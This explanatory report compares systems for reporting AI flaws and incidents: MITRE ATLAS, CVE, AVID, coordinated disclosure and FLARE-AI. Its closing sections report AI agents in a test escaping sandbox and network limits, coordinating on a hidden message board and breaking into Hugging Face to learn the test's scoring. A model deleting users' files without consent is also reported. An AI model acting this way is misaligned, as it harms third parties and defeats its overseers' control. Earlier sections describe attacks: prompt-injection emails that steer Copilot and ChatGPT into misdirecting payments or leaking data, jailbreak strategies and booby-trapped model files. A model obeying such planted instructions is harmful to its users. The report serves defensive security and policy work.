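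In September 2025, MITRE began publishing a maturity level for each technique. The lowest level, "Feasible", means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The higher levels are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". The labels can lag behind events. The July 2026 release rates phishing with deepfakes as only "Feasible", although the entry cites an alleged scam that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

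### One email, several techniques

A case study from August 2024 shows how ATLAS breaks an attack into parts. The security company Zenity wanted to make Microsoft 365 Copilot give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier. Copilot stored incoming emails in a database that it searched for answers, so Zenity only had to send the employee an email.

MITRE reproduces the email and colours its text by technique. One passage contains the attacker's account number and is worded like the question an employee would ask before paying the supplier, so that Copilot's search will find it. Another tells Copilot to use only this email and ignore everything else. The email also tells Copilot how to cite it, which makes the answer look properly sourced. An employee who trusts the answer sends the money to the attacker.

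Splitting the attack up like this helps defenders see more than one place to interrupt it. They could keep strangers' emails out of the search, or have someone phone the supplier before a large payment. The phone call would work even if Microsoft changed nothing. In the case study, Microsoft responded that it was investigating and continuously improving its systems, which gives customers no corrected version to look for.

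Many attacks combine AI techniques with ordinary ones. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems, used both when it set out to disrupt an internal cloud service. It found a valid account and took data, as any intruder might, and it also crafted inputs to fool a model. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) reports that MITRE updates ATLAS when it releases a new version of ATT&CK, so a security team can describe the whole operation in one vocabulary.

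### Attacks with no bug to fix

Ray is a free framework for running AI work on clusters of machines. Anyone who can reach its job interface can run code on the cluster without a password. Researchers reported this and four other problems to Anyscale, which maintains Ray. Anyscale promptly fixed the other four, but it considers the missing password check a design decision because it expects customers to run Ray on a protected network. However, Ray's default settings may expose a cluster to the internet.

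The password problem is listed as CVE-2023-48022 with the status "disputed". Researchers at the security company Oligo found that scanners left it out for that reason. Meanwhile, attackers used exposed clusters for at least seven months. Colter and colleagues report that the attackers stole sensitive information and mined cryptocurrency. Oligo's researchers valued the compromised machines at nearly $1 billion.

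ATLAS can include this campaign without settling whether Anyscale's design was a vulnerability. A security team that reads the case study learns the most urgent lesson, which is to take Ray off the public internet. However, an ATLAS entry doesn't oblige anyone to act. The CVE Program at least has rules about who must respond to an ID request and how to contest a refusal.

Other cases don't involve even a disputed bug. Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers. Many of those queries probably looked like a paying customer's. Microsoft investigated an espionage operation whose malware, SesameOp, received commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building chat applications. MITRE lists both as incidents, but it is hard to see what the affected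 version in a CVE Record would be for either.

It is easy to confuse a technique with a vulnerability, even for MITRE, which maintains ATLAS and helps run the CVE Program. Its case study of the Proofpoint spam filter attaches CVE-2019-20634 to the code that researchers published to explain their attack, but the National Vulnerability Database uses the same ID for the weakness in Proofpoint's product.

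### Model files, emails and jailbreaks

The hostile model file has a close match in ATLAS. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found files on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that gave an attacker control of any computer that loaded them. The files were in pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file. Hugging Face had a scanner for such files, but it could only check a file that unpacked completely. The attackers had apparently corrupted theirs on purpose, so that the hostile code ran before the unpacking failed.

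Hugging Face removed the files and improved the scanner, but MITRE warns that pickle files are "fundamentally unsafe" and that other doctored files may still get through. The two catalogues complement each other here, because a CVE ID would cover only a faulty library, while ATLAS covers the attacker's use of the doctored file.

A legitimate product can qualify for a CVE ID when an attacker tampers with it. In July 2025, someone altered Amazon Q, a programming assistant, by adding instructions for an AI agent to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version without noticing, but a syntax error kept the code from running. The product received the ID CVE-2025-8217.

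ATLAS and the CVE Program both have an entry for EchoLeak, a real case of the email that makes an assistant leak files. ATLAS also makes it easier to see that other companies have the same problem. In 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated an attack called ZombieAgent, which hid instructions in an email to a ChatGPT user. OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from constructing web addresses that could carry stolen data, so Radware's email listed ready-made addresses, one for each character, and ChatGPT spelled out the user's data by opening them one at a time. OpenAI doesn't usually assign CVE IDs to problems on its own servers, so a reader who relied on CVE Records could easily miss the resemblance to EchoLeak.

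The prompt that defeats several companies' guardrails fits an ATLAS technique called "LLM Jailbreak". The entry describes nine common strategies, including role play, fiction and a slow escalation over many messages. It also covers attackers who alter a model's weights to remove its refusals. MITRE defines the technique by its aim, to obtain output that the model "is intended to withhold", so it doesn't have to decide whether a guardrail is a security policy.

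But the single ATLAS entry "LLM Jailbreak" covers every jailbreak, so four companies that wanted to know whether they had all received the same prompt would learn nothing from agreeing that it belonged there. A CVE ID would be specific enough to help them, but the CVE Program's rules discourage assigning one. A customer also can't use ATLAS to find out which chatbot resists the prompt.

A jailbreak can still get a case study if someone uses it in a larger operation. A group called Storm-2139 used customers' exposed credentials to access Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, then supplied tools that bypassed its guardrails. People used the tools to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft sued the group, a remedy that wouldn't appear in a software advisory.

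### Failures without an adversary

ATLAS would cover the biased screening model only if an attacker had caused the bias. MITRE's *Societal Harm* entry includes harm to the general public or to "specific vulnerable groups", but it is a subdivision of the technique *External Harms*, which concerns adversaries who "abuse their access to a victim system". The related entry on harm to individuals, MITRE's *User Harm*, refers to "victims of the attack". The screening model would therefore fit if somebody had poisoned its training data to make it mark down one group, but not if it had learned to do so from an employer's past decisions, even though the applicants would get the same scores.

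ATLAS includes Microsoft's chatbot Tay because people deliberately attacked it. In 2016, users of the forum 4chan organised a campaign of abusive tweets to Tay, which learned from its conversations and began to abuse people in turn. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. A chatbot that picked up the same language from ordinary users might upset just as many people, but MITRE would have no adversary to describe.

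ATLAS has suitable names for nearly everything the agent did when it entered another organisation's system. It lists techniques for finding badly stored credentials and using valid accounts, and a tactic for moving from one system to another. The organisation's security staff could use these to describe the break-in accurately, and would have trouble only with the adversary's goal. Neither the agent's user nor its developer wanted a break-in. The staff could name the agent as the adversary, but it was trying to finish its task, while the tactics describe people trying to steal from or damage an AI system.

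MITRE has added much about agents, but ATLAS remains a catalogue of attacks. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE developed or updated more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies in the phase of work that ended in April 2026. Cunningham and Dotter acknowledge that agents can make decisions and act with less human oversight, but they present this mainly as an opportunity for adversaries. For example, the technique for an agent's use of tools concerns adversaries who "use their access to an AI agent" to get at its tools.

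A fault that no attacker caused can enter ATLAS, but only once an attacker finds a use for it. For example, language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. ATLAS includes this because an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for programmers to install it.

ATLAS has also expanded beyond attacks on AI systems. In 2025, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) planned to add coverage of "the malicious use of AI in cyber". One resulting case study concerns LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to write the commands it runs on a victim's computer. Ukrainian authorities attributed it to Russian state hackers. No one attacked the model, so a case can qualify even if the victim isn't an AI system, but it must still involve an attacker.

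MITRE says it chose this focus because conventional security models miss some of the ways to attack AI. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) lists the intended uses of ATLAS, including threat assessments and exercises in which a company's own staff play the attacker. These uses all depend on predicting what an attacker will do. Model bias involves no attacker to predict, so adding it would probably make the catalogue less useful for planning a defence. In the same fact sheet, MITRE invites people to help shape future tools for bias and privacy, which suggests that it considers those problems important but wants to handle them elsewhere. Leaving them out of ATLAS does harm only if a company treats the catalogue as a complete list of what can go wrong with AI.

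### Sharing incidents in confidence

In October 2024, MITRE announced a separate, broader scheme for sharing AI incidents. MITRE (2024) described it as covering "attacks or accidents", so it could accept the agent's break-in. MITRE compared the scheme to CVE and to an aviation database it runs, where participants share safety information to find hazards before they cause harm. The aviation comparison fits the agent's break-in much better, because safety engineers routinely study failures that nobody intended.

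Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. The format builds on STIX 2.1, a standard that security teams already use to exchange information about threats. Colter and colleagues emphasise four kinds of information: the AI components involved, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The organisation that reported the agent would have an obvious answer for each of these except the attacker.

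After receiving a submission, MITRE considers admitting the sender's organisation to a trusted group whose members receive anonymised data about each other's incidents. Bieringer and colleagues found no established procedure for reporting AI security incidents, and they wanted a scheme that covered supply chains in more detail than MITRE's.

Anonymity encourages companies to report failures they would never announce publicly, but it also limits who benefits. A rejected job applicant could submit a complaint about the screening model, if MITRE agreed that it described an accident, but couldn't join the group, which admits only organisations. If a company reported that somebody's agent had broken into its network, the other members could check their own systems for similar intrusions, but they might never learn whose agent it was.

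## The wider category of flaw, and the AI Vulnerability Database

Few of the institutions described so far would clearly accept a report about the biased screening model, because no attacker caused the bias. One response is to use the wider category of "flaw", which covers any condition or behaviour that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, with or without an attacker. All five test reports describe flaws, so a finder who uses this category doesn't have to choose between security and safety before reporting a problem. The wider category is harder to use when somebody has to check the report and decide how urgent it is.

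### A vulnerability database that includes bias

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a public catalogue of ways AI systems fail. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, an American non-profit, runs it. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines AI vulnerabilities to include unintentional failures, such as demographic bias, poor training data and a model's oversensitivity to small changes in its input. AVID therefore uses "vulnerability" for roughly what others call a flaw. It also covers attacks, but unlike MITRE's ATLAS, it doesn't require an entry to involve an attacker.

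AVID's taxonomy has no "safety" domain and sorts failures by their effect into three others: security, ethics and performance. A second scheme sorts failures by six stages of development, from understanding the business problem to deploying the system. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* offers the first scheme to auditors and the second to developers. An entry can have tags from more than one domain, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, so AVID can file a jailbreak under both security and ethics.

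AVID also separates single observations from general problems. In AVID's *Database*, a "report" records one occurrence of a failure with the evidence for it, while a "vulnerability" records a failure that recurs, and can bring together several reports. There are four types of report, with increasing amounts of quantitative evidence:

- An issue rests on one example or a handful.
- An advisory draws on several incidents but has no measurements.
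- A measurement includes data and a metric.
- A detection is a measurement that crosses a critical threshold or passes a statistical test.

This suits AI models better than a choice between vulnerable and not vulnerable. Someone who gets one alarming answer from a chatbot can file an issue without claiming to know how often the model gives such answers.

### One bias entry and one security entry

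The first vulnerability recorded in AVID, AVID-2022-V001, concerns bert-base-uncased, an early language model from Google. AVID (2022) describes significant gender bias in the model's sentence completions, including negative social and professional stereotypes about women. The entry is based on two reports, both detections. One used HONEST, which measures how often a model completes sentences about people with hurtful words. The other used WinoBias, a set of sentences for testing whether a model associates particular jobs with men or women.

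AVID filed the entry under ethics, in the group fairness subcategory. The entry lists Hugging Face, which hosts the model, as the deployer, but leaves the developer blank. It has no severity score and no corrected version. An employer planning to build a screening tool on this model could still learn from the entry that the model needs testing on job applications first, or that a different model might be better.

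The security entry is AVID-2026-R0959, a report that AVID imported from the CVE system. It concerns a bug in GitLab that let a user with permission to import projects run code on GitLab's server by importing a malicious project. AVID (2026) gives the CVE ID, a severity score of 9.9 out of 10 and the versions that fix the bug.

The GitLab bug involves no AI model, but AVID included it because many teams use GitLab to build and deploy AI systems, and an attacker could use the bug to tamper with those systems. The same reasoning would admit a serious bug in almost any tool that programmers use. AVID (2026) also lists a bug with a much closer connection to AI, in CVAT, a program for labelling training images.

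The security entry is more complete than the bias entry, but AVID added little to it except the reason for including it. The score, versions and description already existed in a form a scanner could use. The bias entry contains information that the CVE Program wouldn't have published.

### What AVID contains now

AVID relaunched in 2026 with 277 new reports, according to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*. The reports include CVE Records for AI software, jailbreaks from Mozilla's 0DIN, results from automated tests, and failures submitted by companies such as the security firm Wiz. Majumdar promised a new release every week or two, and the numbering of the 2026 reports has since passed 1,500.

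That total is a poor measure of how many different problems AVID has found. Many reports come from garak, a program that runs sets of hostile prompts against a model, and AVID publishes a separate report for each set run on each model. One scan of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, produced at least 51 reports, including one on instructions hidden in a CV.

One advantage of AVID over the CVE Program and ATLAS is that it has dozens of individually numbered reports on particular jailbreak techniques that work on several companies' models. For example, AVID-2026-R0060 describes a technique called "Hex Recipe Book". If four companies all agreed to use AVID numbers, they could compare them to check whether they had received the same jailbreak. Security teams may also come across these records in their ordinary data, because VulnCheck added AVID to its feeds in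 December 2025 (*AI Vulnerability Database*, 2025).

With the relaunch, AVID also stopped publishing new vulnerabilities. Majumdar explains that people who work on AI failures have not agreed on a definition of an AI vulnerability, so for now every new submission remains a report. This is a sensible way to avoid an argument, but grouping related reports is useful. The bias entry, for example, was useful partly because it combined two measurements made in different ways. If nobody groups the new reports, readers have to work out for themselves which ones describe the same failure.

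AVID has also narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, meaning large generative models and the tools and applications built with them. The screening model now qualifies only if it is built on a general-purpose model. If the employer trained a simple model on its own past hiring decisions, AVID would no longer accept the report, even though the applicants would face the same discrimination. Entries from before 2025 remain in the database as legacy records.

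AVID makes it easier to file a report than to get a response to one. Early submitters disliked the long submission form, so an AI agent can now draft a report from a single web link. But *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) pointed out that databases like AVID had no procedure for coordinating disclosure with a developer, and no way for the developer to rebut a report. It proposed a procedure that would allow both.

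### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues modelled their proposal on coordinated disclosure for software, and used the word "flaw" where AVID had broadened the meaning of "vulnerability". With the new term, rules about fixing known vulnerabilities promptly don't apply to biased models. But a CVE Record can trigger a scanner alert or a government deadline, and a flaw report triggers nothing comparable.

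Cattell and colleagues start from the fact that models are expected to make mistakes. Users expect a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is almost worthless. Even thousands of missed emails may only lead the developer to update the training data. A report is valuable if it gives an easy way past the filter, because the developer may then have to change how the system works. They therefore want reports about models to meet a standard of statistical validity, which an ordinary bug report doesn't need.

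They also want to cover harms that ordinary vulnerability reports leave out. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model is unbiased, and someone later finds that it is biased against a group the auditor didn't examine. The people in that group need to know, the developer needs a chance to correct the model, and the auditor needs to test more groups next time. But reports of bias can be biased too. A finder with a political grievance against a moderation system might collect only the decisions that look unfair, and outsiders would have trouble telling that report from an honest one.

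Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. The intent is what the developer says the model is for and how well it should work. The scope includes the limitations the developer admits and doesn't plan to fix soon. Both would appear in an expanded version of the model card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model.

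Under this definition, the same behaviour can be a flaw in one product and not in another. For example, the card for a language model may list hate speech as a possible output, while the card for a finished chatbot may describe a filter that blocks it. Hate speech from the chatbot would then be a flaw, but hate speech from the language model would not, because its card documents that behaviour. The definition also gives finders a clearer standard than the CVE Program's "security policy", which is undefined.

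Its obvious weakness is that a model can have no flaws if its developer promises nothing. Cattell and colleagues describe the card for one of Mistral's early models as too sparse for their process. Their remedy is a "common use" clause. If enough people use a model for some purpose, the developer must accept reports about that purpose even if the card never mentioned it. They don't set the threshold, which would be hard to agree on because often only the developer knows what people use the model for. The broader definition of a flaw partly avoids this problem by including implied policies. For example, an employer who buys a screening model can reasonably assume that it doesn't discriminate, even if the documentation doesn't say so.

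The developer would review each report first. It could reject a report if the examples don't show what the finder claims, the behaviour is out of scope, or the sample is poor. The finder could then appeal to an independent panel. An appeal matters most when only the developer has the data that would settle the question, because the panel could examine that data without releasing it and decide whether it refutes the report. If the report succeeds, the developer would add the examples to its regular tests, since a problem that disappears from one version of a model may come back in the next.

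### When a failure rate is evidence of a flaw

Cattell and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose developer promises a false positive rate of 0.001, meaning that it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless programs. At that rate, a finder who tests it on 10,000 harmless programs should expect about ten false alarms.

If the detector raises 14 false alarms, the finder has little to report, because a detector with exactly the promised false alarm rate would raise 14 or more in about 14% of such tests. If it raises 25, the finder has strong evidence of a flaw, because a detector with the promised rate would raise that many or more in fewer than 1 in 20,000 tests.

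These figures assume that the finder chose the programs fairly and reported every test. Someone who ran twenty tests on a perfectly good detector would expect two or three of them to produce at least 14 false alarms, and could submit only those. This is the main reason to keep automatic records of everything a finder tried.

A report about the screening model would compare two groups. Suppose the model passes 50% of the applicants in one group and 40% of equally qualified applicants in the other. With 50 applicants in each group, a fair model would produce a gap at least that large by chance about a third of the time, and with 500 in each group, less than once in 500 tests. A rejected applicant has only their own result, which can't show a gap between groups. The employer probably has enough data to show the bias, but may not want to look for it.

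Cattell and colleagues accept that a developer may consider certain behaviour unacceptable even once, in which case a report doesn't need statistics. If a company says that its agent never uses credentials it wasn't given, a single reliable log of the agent using such credentials is enough to show a flaw. The report about the agent's break-in is therefore easier to accept here than under a bounty that requires the finder to reproduce the problem.

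### Bounties for flaws

Organizations had already tried paying outsiders to find problems other than security bugs. In 2021, Twitter ran a bounty for bias in the algorithm that cropped users' pictures, and the group Queer in AI later held one for harms to queer people. Cropping suits a bounty because the algorithm has one narrow job, so an entrant can run many pictures through it and compare the results. The first large test of coordinated flaw disclosure used a general-purpose chatbot, which is much harder to judge.

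The test took place over two days in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports of flaws. Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a model meant to catch harmful requests and answers. The organisers wrote a model card with deliberately unachievable claims and challenged participants to disprove them. They paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available for bounties.

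The judges asked whether a problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. Most participants used an online tool that recorded every prompt and answer, so they couldn't hide the attempts where the model behaved well.

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each submission to a small scientific peer review. To save time, the judges began with quick checks and examined a report fully only if it passed them. They returned most reports at the first stage, usually because the finder had shown only a single example of a known kind of failure. One working example is often enough in ordinary security work, but for a model it might be one of the errors that everybody expects.

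The participants were used to the security standard, and some found the new one frustrating. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single prompt and kept a $500 reward for a systematic failure. Participants then produced so many jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day. One security engineer complained about the original standard and the later change, but learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think this participant would have given up without the small payments, and they recommend keeping such payments but limiting them.

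A researcher with a background in policy instead examined the model card's claim that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, which could include legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice and sometimes invented it. Lawyers had already submitted court documents containing cases that chatbots had made up. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, even though nobody had attacked the chatbots.

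The organisers responded by changing the model card to say that OLMo wasn't suitable for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that this makes such harm much less likely among responsible users. It probably helps companies that read the card before building a product, but few people who use a finished chatbot will see it. The response also shows a problem with judging a model only against its documentation, since OLMo gave the same legal advice as before but the advice no longer counted as a flaw.

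To limit this, McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer could list the uses it has tested and treat everything else as unsupported, instead of claiming that a model can do everything and then forbidding uses one at a time. Safety engineers already do something similar when they collect evidence that a system is safe for a particular purpose. Companies that sell general-purpose models have an obvious commercial reason to resist this approach. McGregor and colleagues expect the best solution to combine both approaches.

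The exercise also showed why a model card should describe the whole system. While processing reports, the judges discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in an unexpectedly permissive way. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier, and the participants had no way of knowing about it.

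Although the rules allowed reports of any kind of flaw, most submissions were about getting past guardrails, which is what people at a hacking conference know how to do. The DEF CON judges still had to consult legal experts and work out whether a chemical formula was dangerous. McGregor and colleagues warn that a developer dealing with a broader public would need more kinds of expertise, and they suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about some use of a model should consider forbidding that use.

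The exercise didn't fully test the independent panel. Most of the people who judged the reports came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, but the developer's side made the final decision. The developer also had unusually little to lose, because it had invited the criticism and publishes far more about its model than most companies do.

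### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Even a finder with excellent evidence has to decide where to send it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and even more didn't know about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE.

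The forms vary greatly in length, as these nine examples show.

| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9 to 20 | Yes |
| AVID | 6 | 13 to 19 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| Google, AI bounty | 8 to 9 | 10 to 12 | No |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23 to 29 | Yes |
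| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA | 18 to 20 | 28 to 45 | No |

Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which could discourage an employee who discovers that their own company's model is biased from reporting it. Nine have a way to make a report public, and eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations. The survey predates some changes, including OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty.

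A long form can still leave out information that developers need. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which version of a model the finder used, and whether the finder reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms ask whether the finder has published the problem or is about to, although this strongly affects how quickly a company must act.

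The forms also classify problems in incompatible ways, so someone who reports one jailbreak to several companies can't copy the answers between them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports with their competitors. If the finder stops after the first form, the other companies may never hear about the jailbreak.

### One form and its routing

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI in response. It is a single open-source form that accepts every kind of flaw and incident, a broad approach they take from earlier work, including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). A finder must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests where to send it. If a finder names three affected models, for example, the software adds their developers to the list of recipients. The finder can then send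 the same report to those developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and databases such as AVID.

The experts' comments changed the form in several ways. Finders wanted fewer questions while the people who receive reports wanted more, so most questions are optional and appear only when relevant. An early version had one scale for the severity of harm, but the final version has separate scales for individuals and society, because some problems, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users, may seem minor in one conversation but serious across millions. A field called "policy violations" became "potential policy violations", because filling it in under the first name seemed like an admission of wrongdoing by the finder.

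FLARE-AI blocks the normal submission of reports involving sexual images of children, whether real or generated, and directs the finder to the appropriate authorities. It does this because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. Few of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on such reports.

It is less clear how much anyone uses FLARE-AI. When Longpre and colleagues presented it in 2026, they had a public demonstration, and several partner organisations had promised to connect their own systems to it. Security researchers had tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues give no figures for live reports, and they leave future research to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. If too few recipients connect to it, FLARE-AI could become a thirteenth form for finders to consider.

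### Sorting a category that includes everything

The category "flaw" may be too broad to manage. A security team that accepted every flaw could spend its time on reports of offensive limericks and neglect an assistant that was leaking files. Longpre and colleagues reply that a system can accept everything if it classifies reports early. Apart from the question about images of children, FLARE-AI's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The answers divide reports into four types. The five test reports would probably sort as follows.

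| Report | Harm already? | Possible malicious use? | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile model file | No, only a demonstration | Yes | Vulnerability |
| Email that leaks files | Yes | Yes | Security incident |
| Prompt that defeats several guardrails | Not yet | Yes | Vulnerability |
| Biased screening model | Yes | Probably not | Incident |
| Agent that enters another system | Yes | Perhaps | Incident or security incident |

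This is a good way to choose recipients. It also makes the jailbreak easy to classify, because the test is whether anyone could use it maliciously, whatever the finder intended. But almost any flaw, perhaps even the screening model's bias, could be useful to someone with bad intentions.

Early classification also leaves the most laborious work undone. At DEF CON, the judges easily recognised jailbreaks but spent two days deciding whether each one showed a systematic failure. FLARE-AI accepts statistical evidence but doesn't require it. FLARE-AI could even increase the total work, because one careless report can now reach dozens of organisations. Google has already stopped accepting reports about its products in one of its bounties because of invalid automated submissions. Some security researchers who tested FLARE-AI foresaw part of this problem and suggested software to detect reports that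 differ only in the wording of a prompt.

The people who receive these reports also need a way to compare them. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, point out that CVSS scores don't adequately reflect harm from bad decisions. They propose another AI vulnerability database, with its own IDs, and want severity scores that analysts would revise as a model changes. They consider the design of such scores an open research problem.

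The wider category does make triage harder, but this is a stronger objection to handling all reports in a single queue than to collecting them through a single form. A company can send reports of leaks to its security staff and reports of biased models to people who understand discrimination, as long as it employs both. Each company would still apply its own scope rules, so a jailbreak reported through FLARE-AI would be no more eligible for OpenAI's public bounty than one reported by email.

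It will also be difficult to learn how often companies turn these reports away. FLARE-AI doesn't keep copies, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves. If a finder sends a report only to a company and the company closes it, FLARE-AI has no record of the report. A finder can avoid this by also sending the report to a public database such as AVID, but the entry would describe the flaw and might not include the company's decision.

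## Failures with no attacker, and the duty to report incidents

A flaw is a defect that might cause harm, and an incident is an event that already has. If a model that screens job applicants marks down one group, it is flawed before anyone uses it, but the first incident occurs when it rejects a qualified applicant from that group. The flaw may cause thousands of incidents, or none if the employer never uses the model. People may also notice an incident long before anyone identifies the flaw that caused it.

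The judges at DEF CON wanted finders to show a pattern, but someone who reports an incident only has to show that it happened and that an AI system played a part. The report doesn't need an attacker, a version number or a fix, so incident databases can accept many failures that don't qualify for vulnerability databases.

### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system was implicated in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. It uses "issue" for a harm that hasn't yet occurred or that nobody has detected. Editors group the news reports about each incident under a number. AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* lists six reports under Incident 939, a surveillance campaign against critics of the Chinese government. A developer had allegedly used OpenAI's technology to debug the surveillance software.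 There was no vulnerability for a CVE Record to describe, because the product is meant to debug code.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more on automation. Software collects news articles, and AI writes the summaries and explains the labels. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard.

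In July 2026, the monitor added OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). The model had deleted the files without its users' consent, and nobody had attacked it. The monitor labels the entry an incident because the harm was real and the model's role in it was "pivotal". It also has an entry on a company reorganisation, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A vulnerability database would probably include neither entry.

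The automation makes the monitor broad but uneven. It has at least two entries for the same attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, so counting entries would overstate the number of attacks. The two entries also disagree. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) lists the cloud company Modal among the breached companies. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) describes a break-in at one of Modal's customers and says Modal's own platform was not breached, which matches Modal's account.

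*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, is a smaller catalogue of 44 cases. METR took 24 of them from public documents, including 21 from reports that Anthropic published with its models. Anthropic probably accounts for so many mostly because it publishes more than other companies, though the count makes its agents look unusually badly behaved. Companies supplied two further cases anonymously, an approach MITRE also uses in its confidential sharing scheme.

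These collections include only failures that someone has made public, so a biased screening model may never appear in them unless a journalist investigates it. The 2026 agent cases show that much can depend on what a company chooses to disclose and what it calls the event.

### One attack, several headings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many already had the correct answer, and the attack did not improve their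 scores.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July without knowing who the intruder was. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July it found evidence connecting them to the break-in and contacted Hugging Face again. It disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July.

The agents had also exploited weaknesses in Artifactory, a program OpenAI used to manage software packages. OpenAI reported these to the supplier, JFrog, through ordinary coordinated disclosure, and worked with it to test the patches. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, one of the weaknesses later received a CVE ID. Coordinated disclosure therefore worked for these weaknesses, which resembled the React bug. But JFrog couldn't have patched the agents' readiness to break into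 another company's servers to pass a test, and that readiness has no CVE ID.

OpenAI calls that part misalignment, meaning that the models acted against the goals of the tasks it had set them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the attack a "warning shot". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber agency, told businesses about the attack three days after OpenAI disclosed it, and described it as "testing conducted by OpenAI". These descriptions are all accurate, but a security team that read only the word "testing" might not realise that the agents had entered a real company's systems without permission.

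The difference between the headings may also have mattered inside OpenAI. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance. They blocked one route, rebuilt the affected service and let the tests resume.

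OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. One team had seen the activity as strange behaviour by a model, but it was also evidence of an intrusion, and the people handling the intrusion needed that evidence. The existence of two plans doesn't prove that separating them caused the mistake. OpenAI's new alerts go to both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

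OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They reported that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the web version of the report, has a stated scope of 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July.

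METR has since asked for much more access in such cases. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already recommended that developers and deployers keep activity logs and details of an agent's tools for investigators. Without such records, an investigator can tell that an agent entered a system but may have to guess why.

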